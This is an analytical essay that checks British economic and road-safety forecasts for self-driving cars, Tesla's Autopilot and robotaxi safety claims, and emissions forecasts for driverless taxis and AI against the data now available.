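| Tax revenue | 2 | 4 |
| Safety | 2 | 2 |
| Spending on roads and infrastructure | −11 | −10 |
| Total | 51 | 62 |

The largest item, about two fifths of each total, is time that people could put to better use because their cars are connected. Some of this presumably depends on self-driving, since a driver who has to watch the road can't do much with a better internet connection. Neither forecast separates out that part, so it is impossible to say how much of the £51 billion or the £62 billion depends on self-driving.

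KPMG measured the benefits it forecast against a Britain where cars stayed as connected and automated as in 2015. Car makers were already introducing emergency braking and lane keeping, and would surely have continued. Much of the forecast benefit therefore comes from ordinary progress in cars.

The 2023 total of £66 billion includes £24 billion from vehicles that work away from public roads, such as tractors, forklifts and mining trucks, so it is not comparable with the earlier totals. The remaining £42 billion, from road vehicles, is the closest equivalent to the 2019 forecast. It is about a third smaller and is forecast for ten years later, though the comparison is rough because KPMG used a different kind of economic model and the prices are from different years. KPMG put the range for the £66 billion at £55 billion to £77 billion. About half of the £66 billion is extra economic output,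 and the rest is a money value placed on benefits such as easier journeys and fewer accidents.

Rebound is mostly counted as a benefit in these forecasts. In 2015 KPMG assumed that people would travel more if travel became easier, and counted their gain as a benefit. The 2023 version includes £10 billion a year from effects that accompany greater road use and higher tax revenue, and subtracts £7 billion for the cost of the extra driving. This is a legitimate way to value travel, and it accounts for rebound more fully than most forecasts of lives saved do.

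### Which cars save the lives

KPMG's safety estimate in 2015 started from the claim that human error causes 94 percent of accidents, the same percentage that American officials were using, though KPMG attributed it to Britain's Department for Transport. It then assumed that this would halve by 2030. (The Department for Transport now says that human error contributes to 88 percent of collisions.)

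Fully autonomous cars could not have accounted for much of that halving. KPMG pointed out that Britain had over 30 million cars and bought about 2.4 million a year, so any new feature takes more than a decade to spread through the fleet. If British buyers chose the same mix of cars that British factories made, KPMG's production figures imply that only about 6 percent of cars on the road in 2030 would be fully autonomous. More than half would be at Level 3, where the car drives itself in some conditions but the driver must take over when prompted. The estimate of lives saved depends mainly on those cars and on driver assistance.

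SMMT told the public in 2015 that "more than a quarter" of new cars would be fully autonomous by 2030. KPMG's figure, however, was 25 percent of cars built in Britain, many of which are exported.

The 2019 forecast explicitly included driver assistance, and SMMT noted that 73.5 percent of new cars sold in Britain in 2018 already had emergency braking. Frost & Sullivan's sales figures imply that about 13 percent of cars on the road in 2030 would be at Level 3 or 4. (Level 4 cars need no driver within a defined area or set of conditions.) SMMT also announced that one in five miles travelled in Britain "could be automated by 2030", but 13 percent of cars are unlikely to drive 20 percent of the miles, and even less likely to do so with the automation on the whole time. The one-in-five figure seems to be the share of driving on roads that would be suitable for automation, which is an upper limit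 on uptake.

The formula from the first section gives a rough test of the 2023 forecast. KPMG assumed that 10 percent of cars in use in 2040 would be at Level 3 and 14 percent at Level 4. If their combined share grows steadily from 2027, deaths would otherwise stay at 1,700 a year, and these cars cut deaths by 80 percent on every road, then the cars would save about 2,400 lives by 2040. The other 1,500 lives in the forecast would have to come from connected features such as hazard warnings, which KPMG expected 87 percent of vehicles to have, or from other vehicles and work sites. Even 2,400 is a high estimate, because Level 3 cars would drive themselves for only part of each journey.

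### The government's £42 billion

Ministers have used a different set of numbers. When the Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, the Department for Transport promised a "£42 billion sector" and over 38,000 jobs in *Self-driving vehicles set to be on roads by 2026* (2024). A year later the UK government (2025) gave the same figures for 2035, but said the industry could "add £42 billion to the UK economy". The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* more cautiously describes an industry worth "up to" £42 billion.

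The figures probably come from Connected Places Catapult's *Market Forecast for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a government-commissioned study that also runs to 2035. It estimates the value of sales of such vehicles, and puts the world market at £650 billion. If that is the source, £42 billion is the size of a market, and "add to the economy" misdescribes it. A buyer who pays £40,000 for a self-driving car instead of £35,000 for an ordinary one adds £40,000 to the self-driving market but only £5,000 to spending on cars. The benefit to the buyer could be more or less than either sum.

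The same distinction would explain why the government expects 38,000 jobs and SMMT expects 342,000. The government's figure probably covers jobs in producing the vehicles and their technology, as an earlier forecast by the Transport Systems Catapult (TSC) did. SMMT's total includes every job its model attributes to faster growth across the economy, and only 12,250 of those are in vehicle manufacturing.

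### Twelve cars, each with a driver

The expected date for the first self-driving vehicles has also moved back. KPMG expected cars to be able to drive themselves on motorways in 2017. In 2019 SMMT expected automated vehicles from 2021, in line with the government's ambition at the time, and driverless shuttles in some cities by 2022. In May 2024 the government said that self-driving vehicles could be on the roads by 2026, which was again two years away.

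In June 2025 the government announced that companies could run small-scale taxi and bus services with no safety driver from spring 2026. Wider use would have to wait until the Act took full effect, in the second half of 2027.

The permit scheme for these pilots opened on 15 May 2026. By 4 September no operator in London had completed the first stage, according to Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. On 3 September, Uber and the British company Wayve had started carrying paying passengers in what Wayve called the country's first autonomous ride-hailing service. Every car had a licensed driver ready to intervene and legally responsible for the trip. The cars needed a driver because Transport for London had licensed them as ordinary private hire vehicles, as Ingham (2026) had reported in August, in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in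 London*.

Kersley (2026) reported in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* that the service started with 12 cars, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. None of the cars' miles count as driverless.

Anonymous sources had told the Financial Times that Transport for London caused the delay by failing to produce guidelines. Kersley considers that account too simple, and also blames infighting at the transport authority, the limits of the technology and a power struggle at City Hall. If the technology is part of the reason, the forecasts would not have been fully accurate even with a faster regulator. Motorways, where the early forecasters expected self-driving to begin, have been difficult even for Waymo, which by November 2026 had temporarily taken its cars off them across the United States (Robinson, 2026, *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*).

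### What can be scored before 2030

The headline figures for 2030 are not due yet, but the first two forecasts included uptake for every year on the way. These are the shares of cars at Level 3 or above:

| | 2015 forecast (cars built in Britain) | 2019 forecast (new cars registered in Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 48% | 5% |
| 2026 | 90% | 21% |
| 2030 | 100% | 29% |

SMMT's own 2023 study described the rules as ready for "the arrival of the first cars" with a Level 3 motorway feature, which means that none had arrived by the first of these dates. The share in 2026 is far below both forecasts, and it can't catch up by 2030 because the full Act won't take effect for another year. Both uptake forecasts have failed, and the 2015 one missed by far more.

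Frost & Sullivan wrote that its forecast for Level 3 cars in 2025 assumed new international rules by 2021 and changes to British traffic law by 2022. By SMMT's account, the regulations for the motorway feature were in place in 2023, roughly a year late, but the cars still did not appear. Late legislation is therefore only a partial excuse for that forecast, though it better explains the absence of driverless taxis.

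The 2019 forecast was much more accurate about connectivity. It had 87 percent of new cars connected in 2023, and SMMT reported that year that most new cars and vans had some form of connection. The largest item in the £62 billion is time used better through connectivity, so part of the economic forecast could still come true by 2030 with hardly any self-driving cars. But counting cars can't establish whether people value that time at £25 billion a year.

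The forecast that 3,900 lives would be saved from 2019 to 2030 has not yet failed either, because driver assistance may save some of them. Frost & Sullivan expected collisions to fall by 15 percent within ten years of Europe making emergency braking compulsory, which it thought would happen between 2021 and 2025. If the fall began in 2021 and deaths fell at the same rate, emergency braking would save about 1,100 people in Britain by the end of 2030. Lane keeping, blind-spot warnings and the emergency braking already on the road before 2021 would save more, but together they would have to save about 2,800 people to reach the total. A shortfall is likely, though the annual count of road deaths alone can't prove it.

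Most of the 2023 forecast cannot be tested until the 2030s. SMMT expected mines to adopt self-driving vehicles at a meaningful scale by 2027, farms by 2028 and off-road logistics by 2029. It called for the full legal framework for roads by 2025, which will be about two years late. It also warned that the benefits for 2040 depended on commercial use beginning "in earnest" in the second half of the 2020s. SMMT estimated that the country would gain £111 billion a year by 2040, instead of £66 billion, if adoption came five years sooner, but it published no figure for a five-year delay.

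## Tesla's driver assistance and the 40 percent claim

In the British forecasts, driver assistance accounted for many of the lives that would be saved. Its effect already seemed to have been measured in the United States. In January 2017, NHTSA published a figure suggesting that crashes fell by almost 40 percent once Teslas had Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while a driver supervises.

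The 40 percent figure comes from NHTSA's investigation of a crash on May 7, 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. NHTSA (2017) closed the case without identifying a defect. In its closing report, the agency also compared how often airbags had gone off in 43,781 Teslas before and after they received Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane. It reported that the crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent". According to a footnote, the rates covered all miles, whether or not Autopilot was in use.

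Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted the sentence the same day, and Fortune (2017) treated the finding as support for his claim that Autopilot was preventing accidents. In March 2018, another driver died when a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in California. Tesla responded that the government had found Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40 percent.

NHTSA contradicted this in May 2018, according to Insurance Journal (2018). It called its analysis a "cursory comparison" and said it "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology". The agency had wanted to know whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which would have been a reason to investigate further. A rough check was reasonable for that purpose, but it couldn't support a claim about lives saved.

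### How missing miles can create a fall

Quality Control Systems, a small data analysis company in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the underlying data in February 2017. It had received no decision by late June, so it sued. In July NHTSA refused the request because it thought disclosure would harm Tesla's competitive position. A court then ruled against the agency, and the government released the data in November 2018. The main problem was unrecorded mileage.

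Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles before they get a lane-keeping feature and 10,000 miles afterwards. They have 10 airbag crashes in each period, or 1 per million miles, so the feature has made no difference. Now suppose the earlier mileage is missing for 400 of the cars, and an analyst enters zero miles for them but still counts their crashes. The analyst then divides the 10 earlier crashes by 6 million miles instead of 10 million and gets 1.67 per million. The later rate is still 1, so the crash rate seems to have fallen by 40 percent. Even if the feature had made driving 20 percent more dangerous, the same mistake would make the rate seem to fall by 28 percent.

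NHTSA's spreadsheet had this flaw, according to Quality Control Systems Corp.'s *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019). The cars fell into four main groups:

| Mileage at installation | Cars | Airbag crashes before | Miles counted before | Airbag crashes after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0m | 64 | 52.8m |
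| Known only to lie between two readings | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7m | 45 | 63.2m |
| No reading before installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4m |
| No readings, so NHTSA assumed Autosteer came with the car | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5m |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8m | 192 | 235.9m |

The bottom row shows NHTSA's result, a fall from 1.33 to 0.81 airbag crashes per million miles. But in the top row, the only group with complete mileage data, the rate rose 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21.

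For the second group, NHTSA ignored the roughly 59 million miles driven between the two mileage readings. If half of those miles were driven before Autosteer was installed and half after, the overall fall in the crash rate shrinks from 39 percent to about 21 percent. Cars in the third group had also been driven before getting Autosteer, but NHTSA counted none of those miles. An average of about 1,700 such miles per car would eliminate the rest of the fall.

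The 59 percent increase isn't reliable either. It is based on 96 crashes in 13 percent of the cars, and accounting for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 4 to 140 percent. Quality Control Systems Corp. also fitted a statistical model to this group, and the model implied that cars became less likely to crash the further they drove. Quality Control Systems acknowledged that this might indicate bad data and declined to vouch for the figures.

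Better mileage records wouldn't have settled the question, because the comparison had other biases. Some of the earlier miles dated from before Tesla had switched on automatic braking and collision warnings, which would make Autosteer look better than it was. The data also excluded cars wrecked before they could receive Autopilot, which would make Autosteer look worse. NHTSA could have compared the cars with Teslas of the same age that never got Autopilot, but it didn't ask for that data.

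NHTSA said it was reviewing the analysis "with interest" (Insurance Journal, 2019). Tesla said that the analysis covered only about 0.5 percent of the miles its cars had driven by then, and repeated that NHTSA had found no defect. The age of the data is a fair objection to applying the 59 percent figure to later versions of Autopilot, but it applies equally to the 40 percent figure, which Tesla had been citing a year earlier.

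### Tesla's own safety reports

Tesla began publishing its own crash rates in 2018. For the last quarter of that year, it reported one crash every 2.9 million miles with Autopilot on and one every 1.6 million miles without it. These figures at least separate driving with and without the system. But people mostly used Autopilot on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile.

Goodall (2023) tried to correct for this in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*. A study of 28 cars, nearly all of them Teslas, had found that 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, compared with 30 percent of manual miles. In a national study, ordinary drivers crashed about twice as often per mile off freeways as on them. Given those figures, the crash rate would be about 37 percent lower with Autopilot on even if Autopilot had no effect.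 Tesla's reports from 2018 to early 2021 showed a crash rate 43 percent lower with Autopilot than in manual driving with active safety features such as automatic braking. The correction reduced that difference to 10 percent.

The size of the correction depends on which crashes one counts. Goodall used a broad category that included many crashes in which no airbag deployed, while Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deploys. In the national study, airbag crashes were about as common on freeways as elsewhere (29 and 26 per 100 million miles), so counting only those would leave almost nothing to correct. But the study recorded only about nine such crashes, too few to rely on. Road mix probably explains much of Autopilot's advantage, though the remaining 10 percent isn't a precise estimate of Autopilot's effect.

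Comparisons with the general public also have to account for who owns Teslas. Goodall estimated that adjusting for drivers' ages would raise Tesla's crash rates by 11 percent.

In January 2023 Tesla revised its past figures and merged its two categories of manual driving, with and without active safety features. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) found that the merged rate was close to the old rate without those features, and in 8 of 11 quarters it was higher than both of the old rates. One would expect it to be close to the much lower rate with the features, because automatic braking turns on by default at the start of every drive.

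Tesla's revised figures made Autopilot look considerably better. For the last quarter of 2020, the original figures put Autopilot's crash rate 41 percent below that of manual driving with active safety features, while the revised figures put it 67 percent below that of manual driving in general. Tesla said it had removed duplicates and crashes in which no restraint deployed. Goodall thought some crashes with active safety features might be missing from the new totals, but couldn't confirm this without more information from Tesla.

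#### Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, also works on city streets but still requires an attentive driver. Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles driven with FSD, or one every 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. The company has advertised "7x fewer major collisions".

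Tesla compares its cars with an American average that counts a broader category of crashes. For its own cars, a major collision is essentially one that sets off an airbag or another restraint, but Tesla bases the national rate on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed out that federal data on airbag crashes were available and objected that the average American car is much older than the average Tesla. A Reuters investigation found that Tesla's method inflated its safety figures about threefold, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*. If that correction applies to the sevenfold claim, FSD's crash rate would be a little under half the national rate, before adjusting for Teslas being newer.

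Tesla argues that the better comparison is with its own cars driven manually, and that this also favours FSD. EVwire reported Tesla's claim that, over 102 million kilometres in Europe, FSD had 4.1 times fewer crashes than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. This comparison accounts for the age of the cars and the definition of a crash, but not for drivers who turn FSD off when conditions get difficult.

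Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The shorter window could miss crashes in which the driver took over from a car that was already in a dangerous situation. A badly damaged car may also fail to send any data. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman judged the problems so serious that "we can conclude nothing useful".

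Tesla also redacts the details of crashes involving its driver assistance that it reports to NHTSA. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal crashes in those records, which again don't include mileage.

### What insurers found in other cars

Studies of similar systems from other companies avoid some of these problems, because the researchers didn't depend on the manufacturer for crash data. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, found that insurance claims for damage to other vehicles were 8 percent lower for Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic braking. Adding ProPILOT Assist, which also keeps the car in its lane, brought no further reduction. BMW's equivalent system had no statistically significant extra benefit either. HLDI had reported in an earlier bulletin that early evidence showed ProPILOT Assist preventing crashes.

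Insurance claims include many low-speed bumps in places where drivers seldom use these systems, which could hide a benefit. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore examined police-reported crashes of the relevant types, and her initial results seemed to show one. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist ran into the vehicle ahead 62 percent less often than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, while those with automatic braking and adaptive cruise control did so 54 percent less often.

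But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where the system does little and few people would turn it on. It was also greatest in the dark, and Cicchino found that the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, which could explain part of the difference. IIHS (2024) concluded that partial automation was a convenience feature, like heated seats.

These cars were between five and eleven years old, and newer systems may be better. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a system was on when a car crashed. For Tesla, HLDI found in 2018 that enabling Autopilot on the Model S was associated with 13 percent fewer collision claims, but it found no significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. These findings are consistent with a modest benefit, but the claim that lane-keeping cut crashes by 40 percent is not well supported.

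### A million robotaxis by 2020

Musk's forecasts for driverless taxis are easier to score because they came with dates:

| Made in | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | No robotaxi service until June 2025 |
| January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin with nobody in the driver's seat or supervising from inside | June 2025 | Service began on time, but with a Tesla employee in each car |
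| July 2025 | Service for about half the US population, if regulators agreed | End of 2025 | Missed by a wide margin |
| October 2025 | No safety monitors in large parts of Austin | End of 2025 | First monitors removed on January 22, 2026 |

Musk's 2019 forecast counted customers' cars, which he expected a software update to turn into taxis. Tesla could sell the cars, but the software wasn't ready. In March 2026 the Austin service had about 35 cars with a supervisor on board and one without, according to Electrek (2026). That is less than 0.005 percent of a million. The forecasts for 2025 were closer on timing, and the first cars without monitors came about seven months after the date Musk had given in January. *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported that Tesla planned to enter seven more areas in 2026.

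### Two million driverless miles

By mid-January 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had crashed 14 times in an estimated 800,000 miles, or once every 57,000 miles. Fortune (2026) compared this with two estimates for human drivers, one crash every 229,000 miles and one every 500,000, and concluded that the robotaxis crashed four or eight times as often. As with Waymo, the count includes minor contact that human drivers often don't report, so the ratios are probably too high. But a supervisor was on board for nearly all those miles and may have prevented other crashes.

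In July 2026 Tesla announced more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). There had been crashes, but they may not have been Tesla's fault. In both crashes in the month to mid-July, a human driver hit a stopped or parked Tesla, according to *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez 2026).

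The most recent tally comes from a newsletter critical of Tesla. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted 43 robotaxi crashes since July 2025. Of these, 24 happened without a safety monitor, over nearly 2 million miles through September 2026, though the newsletter gives no source for the mileage. It describes a surge in driverless crashes, with 9 in August and 6 in September, compared with 3 a month from May to July. But if its mileage and Tesla's July figure are both about right, most of the miles also came in August and September, and the crash rate per mile probably fell.

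Twenty-four crashes in 2 million miles is 12 per million, more than three times the 3.5 police-reported crashes per million miles that IIHS found for human drivers in Austin. But IIHS judged that only about 22 percent of the robotaxi incidents it studied might have led to a police report. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have had about 5 police-reported crashes, or 2.6 per million miles. With so few crashes, the uncertainty range is about 0.8 to 5.8 per million, so the cars could be much safer than human drivers or considerably less safe.

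The severity labels can obscure what happened in individual incidents. In September a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists the incident as a minor injury with hospitalisation.

The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, had eight crashes in the two months after its launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, while both crashes with injuries happened in tests with a driver, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Judging the driverless service by all eight would therefore be misleading.

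The term "driverless" can mislead, because people sometimes steer the cars remotely. Tesla employees were doing so in five of the 43 robotaxi crashes, according to Motorhead, and three of those five happened after Tesla began removing safety monitors. These crashes reveal little about how well the software drives, but they do count against the service, because in most of them the car had stopped or couldn't continue without help.

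Even Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to measure a change in deaths, and Tesla's driverless total is less than a hundredth of that. Goodall cites a calculation that 100 cars would have to drive continuously for 12.5 years to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their rate of fatal crashes matched the national average.

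## Emission cuts promised from self-driving cars and AI

Companies have also promoted self-driving cars as a way to cut greenhouse gas emissions. In a March 2017 email to a European Commission official, Uber (2017) wrote that self-driving and electric technology together could help cut emissions "per vehicle mile by more than 90%". The best-known promise about AI came from Google and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which suggested in 2023 that AI could help cut global emissions by 5 to 10 percent by 2030.

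### How much of the 90 percent is the electric motor

Uber attached the study behind its number, *Autonomous taxis could greatly reduce greenhouse-gas emissions of US light-duty vehicles* (2015), by Jeffery Greenblatt and Samveg Saxena of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They forecast that an electric driverless taxi in 2030 would emit 87 to 94 percent less per mile than an average gasoline car from 2014, depending on how clean the electricity was.

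Greenblatt and Saxena also assumed "right-sizing", meaning a taxi company would send a car only as large as the trip required. Americans drive about 62 percent of their miles alone and 25 percent with one passenger, so most of the taxis would be narrow one- or two-seaters. They calculated that such a fleet would use 45 percent less energy per mile than full-sized electric cars.

By Berkeley Lab's own figures, a full-sized electric car with a human driver would already emit 77 to 89 percent less than the gasoline car, yet the lab attributed almost half of the savings to right-sizing. Both figures can be correct because the savings credited to each change depend on which is counted first. Suppose the gasoline car emits 100 units. Switching to an electric motor reduces that to about 17, and shrinking the car reduces it further to about 9, so the motor saves 83 units and the smaller size saves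 8. If the gasoline car shrinks first, the smaller size saves 45 units and the motor saves 46. Counting the motor first is more useful if people are switching to electric cars anyway.

Greenblatt and Saxena thought that most cars would not go electric without automation. They cited a US government projection that battery and hydrogen cars would make up less than 1 percent of American cars in 2030. Taxis would be different because they drive 40,000 to 70,000 miles a year, compared with about 12,000 for a private car, which is far enough for the savings on energy to cover the cost of the battery. This is a reasonable argument that automation would speed up electrification, but the emission savings from the electric motor can be credited to automation only if the passengers would otherwise have travelled in gasoline cars. Compared with a 2030 hybrid car, the forecast cut in emissions was 63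 to 82 percent.

They tested their result against an extreme case in which extra travel, higher speeds and bigger cars raised energy use fivefold. The taxis' emissions would still be 38 to 69 percent below the 2014 car's. With the cleanest electricity, they would also be 8 percent below the 2030 hybrid's, but by the same calculation they would be 85 percent above the hybrid's at the other end of the range.

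The University of Michigan's *Decarbonizing travel in cities with electrified autonomous taxis* describes a later study that also forecast an 87 percent cut in emissions for a city that replaced conventional cars with electric driverless taxis. Electrification accounted for 60 percentage points of the cut.

Greenblatt and Saxena estimated that self-driving taxis would save 65 to 75 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they took over 10 percent of American mileage, but didn't forecast how many taxis there would be. At the same rate per mile, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would save at most about 50,000 tonnes a year, and only if every mile replaced one in an ordinary car.

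### From half the energy to double

Wadud, MacKenzie and Leiby (2016), in *Help or hindrance?*, asked how automation itself would change energy use if nearly all American vehicles had it, taking 2050 as the year. They left the switch to other fuels out of their calculations, which makes their work a useful complement to Greenblatt and Saxena's. For each way in which automation might matter, they estimated a range for cars:

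| Mechanism | Effect on cars' energy use |
|---|---|
| Matching the size of the car to the trip | −21% to −45% |
| Driving in close convoys (platooning) to reduce air resistance | −3% to −25% |
| Less powerful acceleration | −5% to −23% |
| Lighter and smaller cars, once crashes are rare | up to −23% |
| Smoother driving | 0 to −20% |
| Sharing cars instead of owning them | 0 to −20% |
| Less congestion | up to about −4% |
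| Heavier cars with more comforts | up to +11% |
| Faster highway driving | +7% to +22% |
| Travel by people who now drive little or not at all | +2% to +10% |
| More travel because it costs less time and money | +4% to +60% |

The last range comes from treating a driver's time as part of the price of travel. In 2011 a kilometre in an ordinary car cost 71.9 cents, of which 31.1 cents was the value of the driver's time. Wadud and colleagues then used a standard relation between cost and demand:

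new travel = old travel × (new cost ÷ old cost)^e

Published estimates of the exponent e, the elasticity, ranged from −1 to −2.3 for cars. If automation halves the cost of time and cuts insurance by 60 percent, the kilometre costs 53.2 cents. Travel then rises by 35 percent if e is −1 and by 83 percent if e is −2. The cut in the cost of time was an assumption, because nobody had data on how much less people would mind time spent in a self-driving car.

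They combined the mechanisms into four scenarios, which they stressed were not predictions. The columns for cars below are calculated by multiplying the factors they listed for each scenario. The last column is their published result and includes trucks.

| Scenario | Cars' energy per km | Car travel | All road energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Have our cake and eat it too" | −77% | +67% | about −45% |
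| "Stuck in the middle at Level 2" | −18% | +11% | −9% |
| "Strong responses" | −69% | +68% | roughly unchanged |
| "Dystopian nightmare" | +32% | +65% | more than double |

The factors in Wadud and colleagues' best scenario multiply to a two-thirds increase in travel, about the same as in their worst scenario, although they described the growth as only slight. The difference between the two outcomes therefore comes almost entirely from how much energy the cars use per kilometre. When travel grows by two thirds, energy use per kilometre has to fall by 40 percent to keep the total from rising. Smoother driving can't achieve that alone, though at its best it could together with platooning. Small cars could just about achieve it by themselves, and without them the saving for cars in the best scenario falls from 61 percent to about 30 percent.

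The result for "Strong responses" also seems to depend on small cars. If cars use three quarters of road energy (a share that roughly reproduces the other three results), the listed factors imply that the total would fall by about 30 percent. The published result is no change, which is almost exactly what the factors give without right-sizing, so either the table or the total is probably wrong.

Paul Leiby, one of the three researchers, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that efficiency gains would reduce energy use if travel didn't grow much, but that energy use could rise a lot if people travelled far more and some of the expected gains didn't happen. In the second scenario, an 18 percent gain in efficiency is enough because drivers still have to pay attention and so have little reason to travel further. Wadud and colleagues concluded that policymakers might do better to encourage energy-saving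 uses of automation than to hurry full self-driving.

### Thirteen people, then 43 households, with a chauffeur

*Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (Harb, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on the extra travel. The researchers gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for 60 hours in one week. The chauffeur drove the household's own car and would also run errands in it alone, as a self-driving car might. The researchers tracked each person's travel that week and, for comparison, in the weeks before and after.

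Total mileage rose by 83 percent, from 3,344 miles in an average ordinary week to 6,118. One retired person went from 117 miles to 516, while two people's mileage hardly changed or fell slightly. Trips after 6 p.m. rose by 88 percent. About a fifth of the extra miles were driven with only the chauffeur in the car.

The 83 percent figure is rough because the sample was so small, and some of it was due to novelty. The retired participant said so, but she also described longer trips that she had wanted to take for a long time and had avoided because she would have had to drive. Other flaws lowered the result. Some participants felt guilty about sending a person to handle their dirty laundry, and the 60-hour limit meant they had to plan trips in advance. The pilot also left out the people who might gain most, since everyone in the sample already owned a car and drove.

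The team's larger experiment gave 43 households around Sacramento a chauffeur for one or two weeks (Harb, Malik and colleagues, *Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment*, 2022). Some of the households had members who had trouble getting around. The households' mileage rose by 60 percent on average, and over half of the increase came from trips with only the chauffeur on board. Trips by public transport fell by 70 percent, cycling trips by 38 percent and walking trips by 10 percent.

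*Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle Suggest Increased Mobility* (Harb, Walker and Malik, 2021), a policy brief on the same experiment, reported that mileage rose by 121 percent in households with retirees. Older and disabled participants described large improvements in their lives, such as being able to travel at night. An emissions forecast counts this added travel only as rebound, although it was the main benefit for these participants.

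Fagnant and Kockelman had assumed 10 to 20 percent more travel per automated car. If 60 percent is closer to the truth, the rebound formula implies that emissions per mile must fall by 37.5 percent to keep total emissions from rising. Smoother driving, which cuts them by 20 percent or less, would fall well short of that, but replacing gasoline with electricity would be more than enough. However, a week or two with a free chauffeur is weak evidence of how people would travel over many years, and they might send empty cars on fewer errands if cities charged for it.

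### Robotaxis without passengers

Driverless taxis provide data from real use. In *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim analysed the mileage reports that Waymo has to file with the California Public Utilities Commission, from August 2023 to December 2025. They covered 13.8 million trips and 86 million miles, and a passenger was on board for only 54 percent of those miles. For the rest, the car was waiting for a request, moving to a better position or driving to a pickup.

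The share of Waymo's miles driven with a passenger was 36 percent in the first month, rose as the service grew, and levelled off at 55 to 57 percent from mid-2025. At 56 percent, each mile with a passenger requires another 0.79 miles without one. The crash reports had suggested that half of Waymo's miles were empty, which was slightly too high. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, runs a smaller service and had a higher share of empty miles, 56.7 percent in June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Operating activity*.

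Waymo's taxis are electric, as Greenblatt and Saxena expected, but most are ordinary five-seat cars, and they carry an average of 1.4 passengers per trip. Abdelhalim takes that as a sign that few strangers share rides. The forecasts depend heavily on sharing. Uber's email also cited research by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, in which shared self-driving cars reduced the distance driven by 37 percent. Harb and colleagues noted that in the most extreme scenario of the Forum's 2015 Lisbon study, self-driving taxis carried one passenger at a time and the distance driven rose by 90 percent.

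Greenblatt and Saxena's figures for full-sized electric cars in 2030 allow a rough estimate of how empty miles affect emissions. Per mile with a passenger, an electric taxi with Waymo's share of empty miles would emit 59 to 80 percent less than the 2014 gasoline car. But it would emit 79 percent more than the same electric car owned and driven by the passenger, so the saving so far comes from the electric motor, and the driverless taxi service reduces it.

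That comparison makes Waymo look better than it should if the passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a train, and worse than it should if they would have called an Uber. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that more than 40 percent of ordinary ride-hailing miles are also empty, so replacing an Uber trip changes little. Nobody appears to have measured the net effect on emissions, which would require knowing how Waymo's passengers would otherwise have travelled.

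### AI and 5 to 10 percent of the world's emissions

The forecast for AI appeared in a report that Google and the consultancy BCG published shortly before the COP28 climate summit. In *Accelerating Climate Action with AI*, Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues (2023) wrote that AI could "unlock insights that could help mitigate" 5 to 10 percent of global emissions by 2030, using applications that already worked. Matias and Brandt (2023) made a simpler and stronger claim in Google's announcement, also titled *Accelerating climate action with AI*, citing AI's potential to "mitigate 5-10% of global greenhouse gas emissions" directly under the headline.

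Dannouni and colleagues cited a 2021 BCG article for the number, *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, by Degot, Duranton and colleagues. The article's whole derivation is one sentence, which says that "in our experience with clients" AI can reduce emissions by 5 to 10 percent, or 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes a year "if AI were applied to all emissions". It gave no date. The 2023 report turned this conditional forecast into one for 2030 without estimating how much of the world would adopt the technology by then.

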